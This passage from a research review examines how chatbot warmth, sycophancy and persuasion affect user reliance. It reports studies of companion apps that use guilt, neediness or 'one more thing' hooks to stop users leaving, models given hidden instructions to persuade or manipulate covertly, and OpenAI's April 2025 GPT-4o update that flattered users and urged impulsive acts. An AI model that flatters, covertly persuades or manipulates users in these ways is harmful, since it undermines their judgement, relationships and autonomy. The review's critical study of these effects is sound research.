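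The larger effect of context does not show that context matters three times as much as design. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking people whether they wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. People who spend the week debating government policy receive little advice to act on, so the emotional group had more opportunity to rely on the AI in this sense. The ratio of the two effects also depends on how different the researchers made the warm and cold models, and that difference can't be measured in the same units as a change of topic.

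Topic and design are also harder to separate in a real product. The researchers assigned the topics, but a companion app that opens by asking about the user's day brings emotional topics into the conversation. If a different opening would have made conversations less personal, design would account for part of the 8.6 points. If users raise the topics themselves, comparing two products would reveal little about their design unless both handled the same topics.

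The topic effect is not automation bias either, since every participant was talking to a machine. A warmer manner made people report relying on the chatbot slightly more, by 2.7 points, but this does not show that they relied on it too much, because the measure does not distinguish good advice from bad.

The effects of warmth and emotional topics appear to add up without reinforcing each other much. Each alone led about one more person in 23 (roughly 4 in 100) to want the AI more while liking it less. Together they did so for about one more in 11 (roughly 9 in 100). Kirk and colleagues correctly describe the combined effect as considerably stronger, but it is close to the sum of the separate effects.

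### Agreement and willingness to apologise

Flattery can affect a user's relationships with other people as well as with the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues, whose audit found that chatbots often excuse conduct that Reddit users condemn, also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

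In these live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They trusted the chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes. Cheng and colleagues also examined messages that participants wrote to the other person, and found an apology or an admission of fault in 75% of those written after a critical reply and 50% of those written after a sycophantic one.

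One of the experiments varied warmth separately from agreement. Rewriting the replies in the style of a close friend had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Yazan and colleagues, however, found that warmth roughly doubled the odds that people accepted a chatbot's false claims. The influence of warmth may therefore depend on the task. In a personal dispute, whether the chatbot takes the user's side seems to matter more than how kindly it speaks.

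In another experiment, some participants believed that a person had written the reply, and others believed that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed person more, but sycophancy changed both groups' judgement by a similar amount. If deference to machines were responsible, the effect should have been stronger among those who thought the reply came from an AI. This is unusually direct evidence that a chatbot's behaviour, not automation bias, changed users' judgement.

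It is less certain how much of that change is due to flattery. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. The sycophantic version took users' side about as often as commercial models do, but a chatbot that condemns every user is not a feasible product. The researchers did not include a neutral version, and report that people often read neutral replies as agreement.

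The live conversations also concerned ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who was at fault, so some of the people who felt no need to apologise may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence of misplaced confidence, because they at least had an outside verdict against the user.

### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing neutral comparison. Its five studies involved 3,075 people in total. The chatbots all used the same version of GPT-4o and the same instructions about tone, but a second step removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing.

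In the first study, people looked mainly to friends and family, not to AI, for emotional support and recognition of their strengths. In the second, people who had just discussed a personal problem with a chatbot rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one on both, but no higher on the information it gave. In the third, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough.

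The fourth study randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot were asked to complete 12 conversations. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something questionable, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so automatic agreement would often have been unwarranted.

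Participants still preferred to seek advice from people close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70). Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

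The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social networks or high trust in AI advice, so they do not seem to come from a vulnerable minority. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects can have serious consequences when hundreds of millions of people use such systems. That depends on whether the effects last, which a three-week trial cannot show.

In the fifth study, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots without being told which was which, then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected if all three were equally popular. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

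### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when someone tries to end a conversation with a chatbot. They first measured how often people say goodbye, and found a farewell in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three collections. Longer conversations were more likely to include one.

They then tested six companion apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges before sending a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. The replies they counted as manipulative included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, claims that the AI would suffer, hints of something worth staying for, and descriptions of physically holding the user back.

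| App | Manipulative replies to 200 farewells |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) |
| Replika | 62 (31%) |
| Character.ai | 53 (26.5%) |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) |
| Flourish | 0 |

The paper's main figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the rate across all six apps is 31%. De Freitas and colleagues chose Flourish as a contrast case because it focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose. It carried no adverts and sold no premium extras. Its result shows that a companion app can let people leave. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' suggestion that commercial incentives explain the other apps' behaviour, because Flourish is a single app that differs from the rest in many ways. The other five all make money from engagement, yet their rates range from 13.5% to 59%.

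De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on users in experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4 and then chose one of three scripted goodbyes. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot either to wish them well or to use one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes.

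When the chatbot answered a goodbye with a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When it said it wanted to say "one more thing" before they left, they sent 3.60. The claim that manipulation increases engagement up to 14 times is based on this comparison. The ratio is so large because at least three-quarters of people sent nothing after the polite farewell. The time they stayed rose from 16 seconds to 98. The other four tactics produced averages of 0.9 to 1.6 messages.

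Many of these extra messages were attempts to leave. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75% of people repeated that they were going, and 43% replied politely. One person offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST" even when the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm. Measuring engagement by message count therefore doesn't distinguish users who want to continue from those who are trying not to be rude.

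Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. The more forceful replies also provoked anger, which led people to write more but not to stay longer. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, confirmed this for the "one more thing" reply, which raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. The effect was the same after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so the tactic does not depend on an established bond. Similarly, in *Polite But Boring* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), a chatbot that let slip its disapproval of people's choices provoked more resistance than a polite one but was also more engaging.

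In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. Neediness and physical restraint made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect, although people rated it more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company or regulator that relied on complaints could therefore miss the tactic that worked best.

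The first experiment is hard to fault as a test of design because the groups' chatbots differed in only one scripted reply. But it measured how long people stayed, not their reliance on the app. Staying another 80 seconds does not mean that someone has accepted bad advice or come to depend on the app, and nobody has tested whether repeated delays of this kind lead to either.

### Self-reports, payment and time

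Except for the results on goodbyes, nearly all these results are self-reported. A warm chatbot might put people in a generous mood and raise every rating they give. Kirk and colleagues' results are evidence against such a general effect, because warmth raised ratings of the bond but not of helpfulness. It is still uncertain whether scoring a few points higher on a questionnaire about sadness or reliance would correspond to any change in behavior.

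Paying participants makes it hard to study whether they would return by choice. Kirk and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for completing each week, and Ibrahim and colleagues paid a bonus for finishing all 12 sessions. Returning was part of the paid work, so neither trial could show whether a warmer or more agreeable chatbot would bring people back unpaid. Cheng and colleagues asked about participants' intention to return, but people don't always act on such intentions.

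The longest trial lasted four weeks. In that time, warm models lost much of their appeal while participants' separation distress grew, so projecting the results to a year could lead to opposite conclusions depending on the measure. The trials also used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer chatbots may be better at holding people's interest.

### Whether preference makes reliance a choice

A company could object that people rely on warm and agreeable chatbots because they like them, and that adults are entitled to choose which chatbots they use. The evidence partly supports this objection. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants picked the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives. For 45% of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial, liking and wanting rose together, as we would expect if they had found something they enjoy.

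But the objection concerns responsibility and users' interests, not what caused the differences between the groups. Both long trials randomly assigned participants to chatbots, so an existing preference for warmth or flattery cannot explain those differences.

Choosing a chatbot doesn't mean choosing all of its effects. The people who picked the sycophantic version did so after three short turns with each version, because they felt understood. They couldn't have known that using it for three weeks might leave them slightly less satisfied with their friends. Someone could reasonably want comfort after an argument without wanting to become less willing to apologise.

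Early preferences are also a poor guide to later ones. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the warm models' 11-point advantage on the first day later shrank to 4. Training on human approval has the same weakness, because raters usually judge short exchanges, in which warmth is most appealing. After a month, people still found the warm models somewhat more engaging. Their liking had faded but not turned into dislike, and the gap between liking and wanting does not prove that they would have preferred a colder chatbot.

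The objection is least convincing for the goodbye tactics, which kept people in the conversation without making them expect to enjoy it more. A defender could reply that curiosity is the user's own motive, but the chatbot creates that curiosity by withholding something when the user says goodbye. These participants also said goodbye because the experiment told them to, whereas real users who type a farewell have usually decided to go. A fairer test of what people want would offer them a free change of chatbot after a month, when they know what each one is like, and count how many switch.

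## Persuasion experiments and the gap between manipulative behaviour and its effect

Some of the manipulative goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments kept people in the conversation much longer than others, so knowing that a chatbot uses such tactics does not show how well they work. Persuasion researchers have begun to measure propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often a model shows a given behaviour, such as an appeal to guilt, and efficacy is how much the model's behaviour changes what people believe or do. Audits such as DarkBench measure only propensity.

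*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), links each measure to a kind of harm. It defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect the person's capacity to decide. It does outcome harm only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. A chatbot that tries to frighten someone into buying a supplement does process harm even if the person isn't persuaded. But for the EU's legal ban on manipulative AI to apply, significant harm would also have to occur or be likely.

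### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK (3,590 people), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). Depending on the subject, participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to show how far they supported a policy such as live facial recognition by the police, how they would divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred.

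About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For half of this group, the model also had instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. For the other half, it had only the covert goal and an instruction not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

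Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. They could also use bonus money to support a campaign group, back their investment strategy or try the supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The table shows how many of the people who initially leaned the other way switched sides, and how many of all participants committed money.

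| | One-sided cards | AI with only a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, the AI changed more minds than the cards did, both when it was instructed to manipulate and when it had only a covert goal. Its effect on money was statistically significant only in finance. In health, it changed more minds than the cards only when instructed to manipulate. With only a covert goal, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had (50% against 58%).

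Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Health ranks last in large part because its cards, which imitated reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. The AI told to manipulate still switched more people in health than in policy.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to take an action or commit money, although fewer of them strengthened their existing views. Americans donated to policy campaigns more often than Britons. Because these tests pooled people who had talked to the AI with people who had read the cards, they show that the three populations respond differently to this kind of experiment, but they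 don't show whether the AI's advantage over the cards differs between countries.

### Counting cues and predicting success

An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model with only a covert goal. But 49% of the first model's opponents switched sides, compared with 46% of the second's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

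The instruction to manipulate did have an effect in health and finance. It raised switching in health from 41% to 55%, and in both subjects it led more people to strengthen an existing preference. However, Akbulut and colleagues counted cues in real conversations only for policy, so nobody knows how much more often the model used them in health and finance when told to manipulate.

People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources around the user. These are only correlations. If the model appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, guilt would look counterproductive even if it had no effect. The judge was also unreliable on borderline replies, matching ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time. Labelling errors would tend to hide any link between cues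 and outcomes, but they do not affect the comparison between the randomly assigned groups.

Akbulut and colleagues also tested the model on simulated users, and the cue rates roughly doubled, to 64.5% when the model was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it had only a covert goal. An audit that relies on simulated users could therefore overstate how often real people encounter such cues. When the model's task was just to help the simulated user decide, the rate was 1.9%. No human participants talked to that neutral version, so the study cannot show how much an ordinary assistant sways people.

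Neither a count of manipulative cues nor a measured change of mind is enough to show engineered reliance. In the policy study, the two versions would have very different counts although they were about equally persuasive. The change of mind could have come from ordinary arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and not manipulative efficacy. Even when a product both contains the cues and changes minds, the cues might be incidental, and showing that they caused the change requires comparing the product with a version that lacks them.

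### What makes a model persuasive

Cue counts may predict so little because AI persuasion seems to depend mainly on other factors. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Tailoring the argument to the individual moved opinions only 0.43 points further on a 100-point scale. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points.

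Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting the issue in moral terms, were less persuasive than the instruction simply to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. An audit for guilt and flattery would miss a dense paragraph of statistics, because it is not a dark pattern.

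Chatbots that gave more information were often less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, and 78% of the time under other instructions. That version was also about 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its claims were accurate less often. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in size and attribute the difference to later training. Developers can evidently make a chatbot more persuasive without adding any recognisable manipulative tactic. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

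A later project tested the effect of information volume by limiting it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations in which AI systems or people tried to persuade someone. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers did. When participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, a conversation with AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a fundraiser.

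The researchers then made the AI write at the debaters' pace and length, about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of nearly 300 at once. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it level with debaters who had received coaching. Because people were randomly assigned to the two versions, this is good evidence that the length and speed of a chatbot's replies affect what people believe. It is not yet evidence of engineered reliance, because the faster version made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slower one about 12, and some of the additional claims may have been good reasons to change one's mind.

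### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

In all these studies, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a chatbot that was arguing a case. Outside experiments, users normally choose their own topics, and few ask for a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial product and had 3,160 US voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some users to a version with hidden instructions. For the next eight weeks, this version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other users kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

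The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is not statistically significant. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a scale that combined three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

Covert persuasion failed partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than those who gave it the fewest, despite having over twice as many persuasive conversations. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open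 group.

The difference in timing probably exaggerates the contrast. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a covert remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among users who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors found that persuasion by AI fades, with an initial effect of 12.9 points shrinking to 1.9 after five to ten months.

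An evaluator who applies an effect measured in a paid conversation to millions of users could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Few conversations give a chatbot an opening to argue about basic income, but this is less reassuring about its manner, because it can sound warm or certain in every reply. Users also did not reliably protect themselves. Those given the covert version were slightly more likely to call it biased and less inclined to keep using it, but they trusted it about as much as the other group did and sent about as many messages.

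### Being persuaded and over-relying

Suppose a chatbot tells someone who opposes a new railway that the line would cut journey times and pollution more than they had thought, and they decide to support it. If the figures are accurate and relevant, the person has responded sensibly to evidence, and ignoring it might have been under-reliance. If the chatbot invented the figures and the person didn't check them as carefully as the decision required, the same change of mind would be over-reliance. An opinion scale would show the same change in both cases. Over-reliance can also occur without persuasion, as when someone with no opinion about a drug dose copies down the wrong one from a chatbot.

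A quiz makes the difference easier to see, because its questions have right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers while a persuader steered them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Participants chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet promoted 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. With human persuaders, who were also paid for success, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Participants did not know whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, so the machine label is unlikely to explain Claude's advantage.

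These rates are higher than actual reliance because each question had only two options. A participant who ignored the persuader and was right 70% of the time would appear to follow 70% of the truthful suggestions and 30% of the deceptive ones. Even so, the 10-point gap between Claude and the human persuaders on wrong answers is a difference in misplaced agreement, which an opinion study could not have identified.

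In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The model raised their belief by about 12 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 13 when it argued against. When the researchers told the model in a further experiment to use only accurate claims, it raised belief by less than 5 points but still lowered it by 11. They recruited the samples for the two experiments separately, so the comparison is not strictly randomised. A model with that instruction would still make a good reference design, because it loses little of its ability to correct conspiracy beliefs.

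Warning users has a less certain benefit. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved the change in participants' political opinions without significantly lowering their trust in AI. The topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, so the result does not show whether participants became better at rejecting bad arguments or just harder to persuade.

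### What a persuasion study would have to add

A persuasion study can provide evidence about over-reliance only if it establishes whether the chatbot's claims are accurate. Participants' impressions are a poor guide to accuracy. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Checking each claim separately is not enough either, because a model can mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues found that even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a conspiracy theory increased belief in it.

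Researchers would also have to let participants check what they are told. Akbulut and colleagues forbade participants to leave the browser window, since a quick search would have revealed that the campaign groups did not exist, and Liu and colleagues banned web searches. Both rules make sense for measuring persuasion, but they prevent the checking that best distinguishes a careful user from a deferential one.

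Finally, someone may remember a chatbot's good argument for months and never consult the chatbot again, so a lasting opinion does not prove lasting deference. To measure continued deference, researchers need to bring people back with a new question and see whether they follow the same system. The existing evidence is mixed. Participants in Liu and colleagues' quiz followed the AI less as the questions went on, which the researchers attribute to its unreliability becoming apparent. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, people's trust in AI rose after a conversation that had misled them, slightly more than after one that had corrected them, though they had not yet learned that the model had deceived them.

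Researchers could combine these measures in one experiment by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that gives brief answers or one that gives long, fact-filled answers. Both versions would include the same true and false claims, and participants could search the web. Researchers would invite everyone back a week later to work on a different problem. If people using the long-answer version accepted more of the false claims, looked fewer of them up and deferred to the chatbot more readily when they returned, the difference would be engineered reliance. If they accepted more of the true claims but no more of the false ones, the longer answers would have informed them better.

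## What records of real use can and cannot show

In most experiments, researchers observe people for minutes or weeks, usually pay them, and often assign the topics. Records of ordinary use cover millions of people who chose when to open a chatbot and what to ask it. These records can also reveal problems too rare to appear in a trial of a thousand participants. Their weakness is that people also choose which product to use and how much, and those who already rely on machines may choose more engaging chatbots and use them more.

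*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automated classifiers to analyze nearly 400,000 conversations from late 2024. Most signs of emotional engagement, such as seeking support, appeared three to ten times as often when people spoke to ChatGPT as when they typed. These records alone could not show whether voice caused the difference. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users showed no clear increase in emotional engagement. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

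### Signs of over-reliance in interaction logs

Logs can record how people use an answer as well as what they ask. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people rank survival items, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include errors and to defend them when challenged. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers measured over-reliance in the summary and trip tasks by the share of planted errors that ended up in a participant's work, and in the ranking task by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

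The researchers grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and looked for groups with unusually high or low over-reliance. When planning the trip, people who over-relied copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied less copied and pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes edited the result, and tended to read the task page carefully before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, people who over-relied returned to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and finished on their own.

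Nine people who over-relied on the chatbot in the ranking task paused for a long time and then typed follow-up questions. One participant reported arguing with the chatbot and said "it convinced me." These people suspected a mistake but checked it with the system that had made it. Some researchers have proposed counting follow-up questions as a measure of checking. By that measure, these nine would have counted as careful users.

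Such signs can detect over-reliance but can't identify its cause. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, someone may paste quickly because of the 15-minute limit, because they aren't interested, or because they don't know that chatbots make mistakes. The chatbot's fluent style may also discourage checking, but the study can't show how much the style mattered because everyone used the same chatbot. In ordinary logs, an unedited paste also looks the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Researchers could learn more about the cause by randomly assigning people to one of two chatbot designs that make the same errors, then comparing how often these signs appear.

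### Patterns of dependence in companionship

Hours of use are a poor measure of over-reliance on an AI companion, because a person can enjoy a daily conversation without depending on it. Nguyen and colleagues look instead for reliance that is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviours recognisable in a transcript, such as letting the AI judge whether one's feelings are justified. They list 35 harmful consequences separately, so a strong bond does not by itself count as harm.

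The researchers applied both lists to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations and 9.8% of users' messages. Five conversations contained 61% of those messages. The researchers could link harm to the AI in 12 conversations (10.5%).

The 63.2% is not a rate of over-reliance. The two most common behaviours were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, neither of which Nguyen and colleagues consider harmful in itself. The behaviours closest to their definition were rare. Claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs appeared in five conversations, statements about not needing to talk to anyone else in another five at most, and compulsive return in one. The data may partly explain why these were rare. Only 63 participants' histories had usable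 timestamps, and the median history spanned a tenth of a day, which is hardly long enough to show compulsive return.

Open AI models recognised 12 of the 14 behaviours well enough to meet the researchers' standard, but one message in five in the test sets showed the behaviour. In real use, where the behaviours are rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 90% of real cases and wrongly flag 5% of other messages. If one message in five shows the behaviour, 82% of its alarms are correct, but if one in a hundred does, only 15% are correct.

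Even a correct alarm does not establish the cause. One man told a Replika chatbot that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and it asked his name. He wrote that he felt it was not listening and that he was heartbroken. The affair clearly caused much of his distress, and the clumsy reply probably added to it, but the transcript cannot show how he would have felt after a better reply.

### Assigned features and freely chosen use

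MIT and OpenAI paired platform records with a four-week randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The 981 people who completed the trial had agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. On the platform, the team also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode.

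Heavy use was associated with signs of dependence in both parts of the project. In the trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how far to exceed the five minutes. Those who socialised less at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and those who used it more reported a larger decline in socialising (−0.22). Both results could arise if some participants were already withdrawing from friends. The MIT Media Lab therefore describes the associations with heavy use as "not causal".

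People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text, which is good evidence that a design can increase use. Yet after adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found less emotional dependence with either voice than with text, though this difference shrank among people who used the chatbot longer. The engaging voice also expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but users did not clearly respond with more emotion.

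The adjustment for time makes these results hard to interpret, because the assigned voice partly determined how much time people spent. If longer use causes dependence, a voice that prolongs conversations could increase dependence overall and still look protective after the adjustment.

Fewer than 40% of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial, which adds further doubt. If some versions drove away particular kinds of people, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, made participants both less lonely and less sociable on average.

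### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In a much larger Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to find conversations that could lead users to adopt false beliefs or to let Claude make moral judgements or value-laden decisions for them. They refer only to "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what users value or what they did next.

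Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those on software development. In 0.018% of all conversations, users showed signs of having already acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The real figure is probably higher, since people may not return to report their regrets.

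These rates are approximate. The researchers report that over 95% of the automated ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

When conversations distorted users' beliefs, usually the user sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. Both sides contributed, and the transcripts cannot show whether a less agreeable reply would have stopped the process.

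Changes over time could reveal more. Sharma and colleagues also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers do not attribute the rise to these models, partly because it was gradual rather than sudden at their release. The rise also occurred within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

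Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. A company that trains its chatbot on immediate approval could therefore reward some behaviour that users later regret.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that combined changes to memory, newer data and a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that these changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

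OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. According to a New York Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. That result is ambiguous, since people may return to a product because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it.

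By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company published two explanations within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases over problems with the model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. Neither includes the A/B results or any figure for how users' behaviour changed.

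The A/B test may be the most valuable of the unpublished records. If OpenAI selected the users at random, as is usual, the test compared two feasible designs on similar people, as an estimate of engineered reliance requires. OpenAI looked at approval and usage, but an analyst with access to the conversations could look for over-reliance.

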